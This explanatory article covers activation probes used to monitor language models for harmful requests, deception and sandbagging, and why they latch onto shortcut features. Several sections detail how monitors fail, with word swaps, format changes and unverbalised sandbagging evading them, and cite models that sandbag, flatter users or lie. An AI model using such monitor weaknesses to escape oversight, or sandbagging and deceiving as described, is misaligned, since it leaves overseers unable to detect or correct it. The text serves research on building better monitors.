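# Why added probe capacity does not overcome shortcut features in activation monitors

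## What are activation monitors and shortcut features?

A large language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector of numbers, then transforms that vector layer by layer. These vectors are the model's activations. An activation monitor is a small classifier, called a probe, that takes the activations as input while the model is running and flags whatever its operators want to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an answer in which the model lies. Training the probe does not change the language model's weights.

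Probes appeal to developers mainly because they are cheap to run. The monitored model already computes the activations, so only the probe adds to the cost, whereas checking every conversation with a second language model can double the bill. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes, the simplest kind, matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model with almost no extra computation. A year earlier, *Activation Monitoring* had found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers. Google now uses probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models, drawing on experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of reviews by other models.

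A probe can score almost perfectly on data like its training data and then fail on data from other sources, often because it has learned a feature that merely accompanied the label in training. Using a larger probe often helps less than expected.

### Building a probe

To build a monitor, the developer starts with labelled texts, for instance 1 for harmful requests and 0 for benign ones, then runs each text through the frozen model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model and keep every token, so a text of $n$ tokens yields $n$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each with $d$ numbers. The probe is a function $f$ that turns those vectors into one score. Training adjusts the probe to bring $\sigma(f + b)$ as close as possible to the label, where $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual measure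 of closeness is cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Minimising the average loss over the training data is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer then picks a threshold $\tau$, and the monitor flags every text that scores above it.

What differs from probe to probe is $f$. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers at each token and averages over tokens:

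$$f_{\text{linear}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The vector $w$ is all there is to learn, apart from $b$. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the score says how far the text lies along it. A probe with one hidden layer, the smallest multilayer perceptron (MLP), first computes a set of intermediate values and sets the negative ones to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

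$$f_{\text{MLP}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(A x_j)$$

That nonlinear step lets the probe represent curved boundaries and rules such as "either property but not both", which no single direction can express. With $d = 8{,}000$ and 100 hidden units, the probe also has roughly 800,000 parameters, compared with 8,001 for the linear probe.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a learned one:

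$$f_{\text{attention}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(q_h^\top y_j)\; v_h^\top y_j}{\sum_{j} \exp(q_h^\top y_j)}$$

Each of the $H$ heads has a learned vector $q_h$ that determines how much weight a token gets and another, $v_h$, that determines what score the token contributes. In the simplest version, $y_j$ is the activation $x_j$, while Kramár and colleagues instead compute $y_j$ by passing $x_j$ through a small MLP.

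These designs differ in capacity and input span, which are easy to confuse. Capacity is the range of functions a probe can express, and an MLP has more of it than a linear probe. Input span is the number of token positions and layers the probe reads. A linear probe on the last token has the same number of weights as a linear probe averaged over the whole text, but a much smaller span. Switching to an attention probe can change both, since its learned weighting adds some capacity, so a gain from the switch does not by itself show which one caused it.

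The span of tokens a probe reads can matter a good deal on its own. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on six outside datasets, including medical records and mental-health texts. The probes that used all tokens (through a plain mean, a mean weighted by the probe's own scores, or attention) did best, with only small differences between them. The last-token probe did consistently badly.

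### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose a developer wants a monitor for harmful requests. Requests come as commands or as questions, which makes four kinds:

| | Command | Question |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | "Write me a phishing email." In the training data. | "How should I word a phishing email?" Missing. |
| **Benign** | "Write me a birthday card." Missing. | "How do tides work?" In the training data. |

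Perhaps the harmful examples came from a collection of attack prompts and the benign ones from a question-and-answer site. As a result, every harmful training example is a command and every benign one is a question, though nobody intended this pattern.

Harmfulness is the intended feature, the property the monitor is supposed to detect. The command form is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but is not a reliable predictor when the monitor is in use. Each cell of the table is a group, which contains all examples with the same label and the same value of the shortcut feature. The two missing cells, harmful questions and benign commands, are the conflict cases, where the two features predict different labels.

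The variable $h$ is $+1$ for a harmful request and $-1$ for a benign one, and $c$ is $+1$ for a command and $-1$ for a question. One rule flags a request when $h = +1$, and another flags it when $c = +1$. The training data contains only harmful commands and benign questions, so $h$ always equals $c$ and both rules score 100%, as they do on any fresh sample from the same two sources. On the conflict cases, where $h \neq c$, the first rule still scores 100% but the second scores 0%.

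A trained probe will usually mix the two features, and the training data don't determine the mixture either. Suppose the score is $\alpha h + \beta c$, with a threshold at zero. On training examples $c = h$, so the score is $(\alpha + \beta)h$ and the probe makes no mistakes as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is positive. On conflict cases $c = -h$, so the score is $(\alpha - \beta)h$ and the probe is right only if $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. For example, $\alpha = 3, \beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1, \beta = 3$ both give perfect training accuracy, but the first is right on every conflict case and the second is wrong on every one. Both rules are linear, so if the activations represent harmfulness along some direction, even the smallest probe can express the rule its developer wanted.

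Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named this kind of failure in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, and used the term to cover several older ideas, including dataset bias and the "Clever Hans effect". One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with each hospital's pneumonia rate.

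The toy experiment by Geirhos and colleagues has the same structure as the table above. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller. It learned location, and once the objects could appear in other corners it did no better than guessing. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder"; nothing in the training pictures favours shape. They also note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this particular shortcut. So the kind of function a classifier can express may rule out a shortcut, which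 is different from being able to express more functions.

### Measuring whether a monitor works

A random split of one dataset gives test examples from the same distribution as the training examples, so the two rules in the table give the same results on them. Distinguishing the rules requires out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source or situation. In a common design, leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, researchers train on all available datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. The more the datasets differ, the more informative this test is. If harmful requests are commands in every dataset, a probe that relies on the shortcut will do well in every round.

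Researchers can then evaluate the monitor with different metrics, and the choice can change their conclusion. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of examples on the correct side of $\tau$, which is closer to what an operator experiences.

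Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is a stricter measure. The developer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of benign texts' scores, so that only 1% of them exceed it, and then measures the share of harmful texts the monitor catches. The low rate matters because most traffic is benign. On a million benign requests a day, a 5% false-positive rate means 50,000 false alarms.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most positives at a low false-positive rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a linear probe on records of AI agents that had sometimes made false claims to their users about what they had done. Its AUROC was 0.979. It caught 18.9% of the 37 deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few deceptive runs, but the steep rise shows that many of these runs scored just below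 the highest-scoring honest material. On the far larger test sets of McKenzie and colleagues, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

Accuracy can also collapse while the ranking stays perfect. Suppose benign texts score between −3 and −1, harmful texts score between 1 and 3, and the threshold is 0. If texts from a new source all score 3.5 points higher, every harmful text still outranks every benign one, so AUROC is still 1. But all the scores are now above the threshold, so the monitor flags every text and its accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%.

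A real probe's threshold can produce many more false positives when the probe is used on new data. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set a linear probe's threshold to give 5% false positives on a curated set of benign instructions. On prompts from real users, the same threshold gave between 12% and 20%, depending on the language model. Part of the reason is that the probe had seen instructions from that curated collection in training, so it gave them unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) moved a simple activation probe between 20 areas of regulation. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943, but keeping one threshold fixed across domains raised the false-positive rate at 95% recall to between 77% and 94%.

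A shifted threshold can be fixed without a new probe by resetting it on benign data from the new source. A shortcut is more damaging because it spoils the ranking, which no threshold can repair. If a probe scores requests purely by whether they are commands, its AUROC is 0.5 over four equally large groups (harmful commands, benign commands, harmful questions and benign questions). On the conflict cases alone, its AUROC is 0, because every benign command outranks every harmful question. Both problems can occur together. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of shortcut learning in a fake-news dataset, a classifier's average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 on unfamiliar topics, and its fixed decision rule became unusable. Safety probes can lose much more of their ranking ability. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probe AUROCs fell from at least 0.996 on familiar data to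 between 0.701 and 0.860 on closely matched harmful and harmless requests.

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst, is a direct test for shortcuts. If 950 of 1,000 test requests follow the training pattern and 50 are conflict cases, 25 of each kind, the command rule gets 95% on average and 0% on its worst group. But someone has to know the shortcut beforehand to define the groups.

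### Four benchmarks with known shortcuts

Much of the evidence on shortcuts and their remedies comes from four older image and text datasets in which researchers have identified and labelled the shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first dataset and defined the groups for the next two in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

- **Waterbirds** asks whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird, and the shortcut is the background, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted 95% of the birds of each kind onto matching scenery. The smallest of its four training groups has 56 pictures, all of waterbirds on land.
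- **CelebA** asks whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures.
- **MultiNLI** asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence, which usually accompanies contradiction. The smallest group consists of 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation and nevertheless follows from the first.
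- **CivilComments** asks whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether it mentions a demographic identity such as race, gender or religion. In the version that merges all identities into one feature, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, count 12,731 toxic comments without such a mention as the smallest group.

A second version of CivilComments keeps the identities apart, so worst-group figures from different papers are not always comparable.

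Sagawa and colleagues trained large image networks in the ordinary way, and on Waterbirds the networks reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The gap was wider on CelebA, where accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. All of the networks' weights were trainable, and the networks fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones.

Unlike the harmful-request example, the benchmarks have a few conflict cases in their training sets (240 of 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds). These cases provide some evidence against the shortcut, and a method can give that evidence more weight. Deep feature reweighting, for example, freezes the trained network and refits only its last linear layer on held-out data with groups of equal size, which amounts to training a linear probe on better-balanced data. A training set of only harmful commands and benign questions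 would have no conflict cases to reweight.

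## Do safety probes rely on shortcuts?

In Waterbirds and similar benchmarks, researchers know the shortcut and have labelled it. Most safety data has no such labels, so researchers have to infer what a probe learned from how its scores change when they test it on new sources, rewrite the text or delete words. These experiments leave little doubt that many probes depend on wording, format or the source of a text. It is harder to establish how much of their failure on new data comes from that dependence, and some popular tests are weaker evidence than they look. Some probes also do well on new data. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues were trained on synthetic conversations and performed well on outside datasets.

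### Harmful requests from new datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones using the last token's activation in the model's last layer. Each training set combined one harmful dataset with one benign dataset. On test examples from the same two datasets, every probe was more than 98% accurate.

They then trained the probe on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, together with either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections of harmful requests. They tested it on three collections not used in training: the benign Dolly and the harmful HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the range of accuracies across seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

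| Harmful training data | Familiar data | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Accuracy on HarmBench is recall at a fixed threshold because all of its requests are harmful, and accuracy on Dolly is one minus the false-positive rate because all of its requests are harmless. A misplaced threshold could therefore produce this collapse in accuracy even if the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones.

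The Dolly results help distinguish poor ranking from a shifted threshold. On Gemma-3-27B, the probe trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 20.8% of Dolly's benign prompts and 16.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests. A probe that scored harmful prompts higher than benign ones would flag at least as large a share of the harmful ones at any threshold. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench, so its ranking was worse than chance near the threshold. In the other five, a shifted threshold could account for much of the loss.

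The ForbiddenQuestions probes learned something subtler than flagging questions, since they flagged at most 11% of Dolly, which also contains many questions. A probe could have learned that shortcut because Alpaca consists largely of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions. It would then miss AdvBench, whose harmful requests are mostly commands.

Scoring well on familiar data doesn't seem to require much processing by the language model. In three models, probes on the first layer scored 94% to 98% on familiar data but caught only 23% to 33% of AdvBench. Last-layer probes caught 34% to 43%.

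The models themselves can recognise these requests. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a text was harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct on each of four datasets. The question may prompt a model to work out something it doesn't otherwise represent, so this doesn't prove that the probe had access to a representation of harmfulness. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) provides better evidence. Its linear directions, fitted to 100 examples per class, separated harmful from benign prompts in 12 models and on three held-out benchmarks. So a usable direction probably exists, but training on the wrong pair of datasets can miss it.

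### Changing the words

To find out what their probes had learned, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same data. These classifiers don't use activations, only counts of words and short sequences of words. Their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%, so the task requires little more than vocabulary. This doesn't show that the probes relied on vocabulary, because two classifiers can make the same predictions for different reasons, and the comparison covered only data similar to the training data.

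A high score from a word-frequency baseline may be better evidence about the benchmark than about the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word-frequency classifiers did well on some standard safety benchmarks but much worse once training and test data no longer shared telltale keywords. *ObserverBench* (2026) omits a planned safety test because a word-frequency baseline solved it, even with one family of topics held out.

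Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-4o replace dangerous terms with harmless ones while keeping the rest of the sentence, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless texts as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless texts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical patterns of instruction.

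The swapped texts are themselves odd, though. The prompt to GPT-4o asked for words that sound or look like the originals, and one of its examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Neither training class is likely to contain much text like that. The result still shows that a garbled request resembles the harmful examples more than the benign ones, but applying the same kind of swap to Alpaca prompts would be a useful control. If the probe also flagged those, it would be reacting to the garbling.

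Rewording has a similar problem, since it may fix the odd phrases as well as change the sentence pattern. These probes also tended to classify unfamiliar harmful requests as benign, as they did with HarmBench. They might have classified reworded harmful requests as benign just as often as reworded harmless ones, in which case the recovery would mean little.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words but make harmless requests, such as "How to kill a Python process". This false-positive rate was again measured at one threshold. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), an anomaly score computed from activations without training a classifier separated harmful prompts from the XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six models. Activations evidently contain enough information to separate the two sets, but any incidental difference between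 the sets could also produce a perfect score.

When *The Illusion of Intent* removed the most predictive words, the AUROC of linear probes trained to detect malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper takes this as evidence that the probes are sophisticated keyword counters, but a probe that only counted keywords would score about 0.5 without those words. An AUROC below 0.10 means the ranking is inverted, and reversing the scores would raise it above 0.90. The remaining text therefore still carries information about the label, and the probe uses it with the wrong sign.

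Deleting alarming words can make a linear probe rank malicious prompts below benign ones if the probe also subtracts points for another property of malicious prompts. Suppose it adds 5 points for alarming words and subtracts 1 for long prompts, and malicious prompts happen to be long. Malicious prompts then score 4 and short benign ones score 0, but deleting the alarming words lowers the malicious prompts to −1. The deletions themselves could also cause the inversion, for instance if they leave more gaps in malicious prompts than in benign ones.

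Deleting words can also remove the intended feature. Without the word "bomb", a request for bomb-making instructions is no longer clearly harmful. *ObserverBench* points out that when words alone are enough to predict the label, removing them necessarily removes the target signal. A fairer test uses the same vocabulary in both classes and varies only the intent. *The Illusion of Intent* found further weaknesses in probes with such a test, which is consistent with the drop in performance on closely matched requests in *The Entanglement Wall*.

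### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Rewriting text can introduce artefacts. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation avoids that risk by testing on whole, unaltered datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied it to 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), prompt injections (instructions that hijack the model, often hidden in emails or tool outputs) and attempts to extract secret information.

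Ordinary cross-validation splits the combined prompts at random, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation, but 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. Neither Fomin nor Wang and colleagues solved the problem by switching to a small MLP.

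The pooled AUROC of 0.912 reflects both ranking failures and differences in scale between probes. Fomin merges two of the datasets for this evaluation, which leaves 17, of which six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pools the held-out scores from all the probes. This compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with benign prompts scored by another, so the pooled AUROC can fall just because one probe gives higher scores overall. The best threshold did vary by dataset, from 0.01 to 0.73. Within each of the six datasets that have both classes, differences in scale don't matter, and AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the severity of the ranking failure depended on the dataset.

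One-class datasets cause a deeper problem in training because an example's source reveals its label. All the Enron emails in the collection are benign, so any sign of an Enron email predicts the label perfectly. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues show how heavily a detector can depend on source. They tested a detector for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms, using text embeddings (numerical summaries of the finished text) rather than the model's own activations. It caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed texts from different models, but 2% when all texts came from the same model. It also distinguished between honest texts written by different models.

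Fomin checked whether one-class test sets explain the gap between results under cross-validation and results when the test dataset is left out of training. They do not, since the gap was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets with both classes. However, the training data for these tests still included the eleven one-class datasets, from which the probe could have learned to recognise sources.

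Activations contain enough information for a probe to use the source dataset as a shortcut. A separate classifier identified the dataset from raw activations with 89.1% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. This is expected, since activations should reveal whether a text is an email or a trivia question, and it shows only that the shortcut was available. To test whether the safety probe used it, Fomin took the 16 directions that best identify the dataset and measured how much of the probe's weight vector lies within them. The share was 9.2%, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Some overlap is unavoidable in this collection, because knowing that a prompt is malicious already narrows down which dataset it came from.

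Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can also be too easy when the datasets resemble each other. When Fomin instead left out whole categories of attack, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench combined fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the probe could no longer train on one while being tested on the other.

### Which parts of a probe depend on one dataset?

Fomin also examined the probes' weights. Single numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret, so this analysis used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a few active components, many of which people can interpret. On Llama-3.1-8B, about 47 of the 131,072 possible components are active for a given token. A linear probe on these components gives component $j$ a weight $w_j$. If $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, the component's retention is

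$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a component has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and at least 1.8 whichever dataset is left out, its retention is at least 0.9. If leaving out one dataset reduces its weight to 0.1, its retention is 0.05. A negative ratio means the weight changes sign.

Fomin calls a component a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 components with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and on Llama it ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have looked like good indicators of an attack. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

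Low retention shows that a component depends on one dataset, but the component may not be a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks through tool outputs, a component that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. A shortcut that all 18 datasets share will have a retention near 1. Weights can also move between components that carry nearly the same information, with little effect on the probe's predictions.

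Removing Llama's 14 shortcut components lowered mean AUROC on the datasets with both classes only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other components compensating, and he does not claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

### Behaviour that shows in the text

Probes for deception and related behaviour can also rely on text that openly states what the model is doing. If a researcher makes a model sandbag by telling it to in the system prompt, the model may mention the plan in its written reasoning. A probe can then score well by detecting the instruction or the admission.

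*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias depend on text that reveals the behavior. Filtering out the revealing tokens lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without putting it into words. The probes' AUROC was 0.58 on the biased model, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 on the sandbagging model, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text.

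Whether this reliance counts as a shortcut depends on what the monitor is for. A written plan to sandbag is good evidence of sandbagging, and a monitor should use it. But a monitor that only reads text could find the same plan. Activation probes would be most valuable when the text doesn't reveal the behavior, and the sandbagging probe did about as well as guessing in those cases.

The reason is less clear. A model trained to give wrong answers may not represent them as deliberate underperformance, so the probe would have no intended feature to find. Further training also changes a model's activations, which could make a probe fitted to the original model less accurate for reasons unrelated to the text.

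### A shortcut or several concepts?

A probe can fail on new data without relying on a shortcut. For example, "deception" may cover several things that a model represents separately, in which case a probe trained on one would not necessarily detect another.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten deception datasets. A standard pair of instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative pair gave 0.721. Matching the instructions to the type of deception in each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, though this is an upper limit because they chose the best match using the test results. Probes trained on the target dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, but a shortcut within each dataset could also produce scores that high.

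Poor transfer doesn't prove that the concepts are separate, either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five types. The probes transferred well between types but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against the instructions. A probe trained on data from these prompts had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It tended to rank false statements above true ones, which would make sense if it had partly learned to detect disobedience. Yet a single linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them.

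Ying and colleagues note that a joint probe of this kind might just add up several narrow directions. They also removed the directions that worked across all the data and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still worked on the type of statement they were trained on but were close to chance on the others, so general and specific directions seem to coexist.

Conflict cases can separate the two explanations because they keep the behaviour the same and reverse only the suspected shortcut. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three such datasets. In the first, the model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. In the second, the false answer is more likely given the preceding text, and in the third, it agrees with the beliefs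 of a character the model is playing. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one test. Failures on simple arithmetic are hard to explain by different kinds of truth. A new linear probe, whose training data included examples in which truth and obedience conflict, passed all three tests.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model is in a test or in ordinary use. When ordinary-use prompts had the format of a benchmark, standard linear probes labelled more than 94% of them as tests. Probes trained on data that separated format from context learned the context instead of the format.

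These designs suggest three tests:

| Test | If the probe uses a shortcut | If the label covers several concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the suspected shortcut within a familiar type of behaviour | AUROC falls, perhaps below 0.5 | AUROC stays high |
| Vary the suspected shortcut where the behaviour is absent | Scores change | Scores stay about the same |
| Break the link with the shortcut in training, then test a new type of behaviour | Detection improves | Detection stays poor until training includes the new type |

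Both explanations probably apply to Fomin's collection. A hidden instruction to email a user's search history to someone is malicious because of where it comes from, so a probe for harmful requests could miss it without having taken a shortcut. But AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench at the same threshold. Across the collection, accuracy varied more within categories of attack than between them, which is hard to explain if the main problem is that each category is a different concept.

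## Why does a probe prefer the shortcut to the intended feature?

If the training data contain only harmful commands and benign questions, the training procedure determines how much weight a probe gives to each feature. One can work out these weights by hand for a linear probe. A feature dominates the score if it moves the activations a long way compared with their other variation, largely regardless of what the feature means.

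### A probe built from two averages

The simplest linear probe, the difference-of-means probe, needs no gradient descent. The developer averages the activations of the harmful texts and the benign texts separately, then uses the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction $w$. A text's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the averages. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls this a "mass-mean" probe and tests it on true and false statements.

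Suppose that turning a question into a command shifts the average activation by a vector $a$, and that turning a benign request into a harmful one shifts it by a vector $b$, at right angles to $a$. As before, $c = +1$ marks a command and $h = +1$ a harmful request. The activation of a text is then

$$x = m + \frac{c}{2}\,a + \frac{h}{2}\,b + \text{noise}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint and the noise covers everything else that varies between texts, such as topic and length.

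In the training data $c$ always equals $h$. The harmful texts therefore average $m + (a+b)/2$, the benign ones average $m - (a+b)/2$, and the difference is $w = a + b$. Both shifts enter at full length because the data never separate them. The average score of a text is

$$w^\top (x - m) = \frac{1}{2}\left(|a|^2 c + |b|^2 h\right)$$

A benign command such as "Write me a birthday card" has $c = +1$ and $h = -1$, so its average score is

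$$\frac{|a|^2 - |b|^2}{2}$$

If the shortcut causes the larger shift, the score is positive and the monitor flags the birthday card. A harmful question gets a negative score of the same size, so the monitor misses it.

If $|a| = 3$ and $|b| = 1$, harmful commands score $(9 + 1)/2 = 5$ on average and benign commands score $(9 - 1)/2 = 4$. The probe is nearly as confident when it misclassifies benign commands as when it classifies correctly. The score depends on the squared lengths, so a shortcut with three times the shift of the intended feature contributes nine times as much.

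Assuming that $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal simplifies the algebra, but the result doesn't depend on it. If they overlap, the score gains an extra term $(c + h)\,a^\top b / 2$, which is zero whenever $c = -h$. So the overlap changes the probe's confidence on training examples but not the average score of the conflict cases.

### Noise and regularisation

The calculation so far has ignored noise. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 3 along the shortcut direction and 0.5 along the intended one. The shortcut shifts the average activation further than the intended feature does, but individual texts vary so much along the shortcut direction that it predicts any one text's label poorly.

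*The Geometry of Truth* also describes a version of the probe that takes noise into account. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within each class. The result is the same as linear discriminant analysis, a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1936. When the noise in the two directions is independent, this amounts to dividing each shift by its variance, and the score of a benign command becomes

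$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|a|^2}{\sigma_a^2} - \frac{|b|^2}{\sigma_b^2}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{9}{9} - \frac{1}{0.25}\right) = -1.5$$

The score is now negative, so the intended feature wins. With normally distributed noise, the two probes compare as follows:

| Probe | Weight on shortcut direction | Weight on intended direction | Average score of a benign command | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on conflict cases |
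|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 3 | 1 | 4 | 71% | 33% |
| Noise-weighted | 1/3 | 4 | −1.5 | 87% | 75% |

Both probes are linear and have the same number of weights. They differ only in how they use the training data.

Noise weighting doesn't always protect against shortcuts, though. If we swap the two standard deviations, so that the shortcut is both large and low in noise, the benign command scores 17.9 and a harmful command scores 18.1. Many real shortcuts are probably like this, because a text's format, such as email or trivia question, hardly varies within a dataset, while harmfulness comes in many forms and degrees.

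Estimating the noise is also hard in practice. For activations of 8,000 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 32 million distinct entries, far more than most training sets can pin down. Developers therefore usually add regularisation, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared length of the weight vector. For a probe trained by least squares on plenty of balanced data, the penalty simply adds $\lambda$ to each variance. Apart from an overall scale, the benign command's score is then

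$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|a|^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \lambda} - \frac{|b|^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \lambda}\right)$$

In the example, the probe relies more on the intended feature when $\lambda$ is below about 0.84 and more on the shortcut when it is above that. When $\lambda$ is very large, the differences in noise barely matter, and the probe's direction approaches the difference of means again. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, has the same limit. A strong penalty keeps its weights so small that every example influences them about equally, and these influences add up to a direction along the difference between the class averages.

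Choosing the penalty $\lambda$ by its performance on familiar data may increase reliance on the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analysed linear regression on data where the label depends only on a core feature, but a spurious feature is correlated with that core feature. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replaced the core feature with an unrelated one and checked whether the model's output still followed the original label. With images, this would mean putting a truck in front of the blue background that usually goes with boats. The expected reliance was zero without a penalty and rose as the penalty increased. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Spurious features that varied strongly along a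 few directions also increased reliance, and evening out that variation reduced it.

Bombari and Mondelli's measure is zero without a penalty, but this result depends on having training examples in which the background varies separately from the object. A training set of only harmful commands and benign questions has no such examples. In the worked example, the noise-weighted probe puts a weight of 1/3 on the shortcut even without a penalty. Very large penalties also bring the measure back to zero, but only because they shrink every output, so the shortcut's share of the score doesn't necessarily fall.

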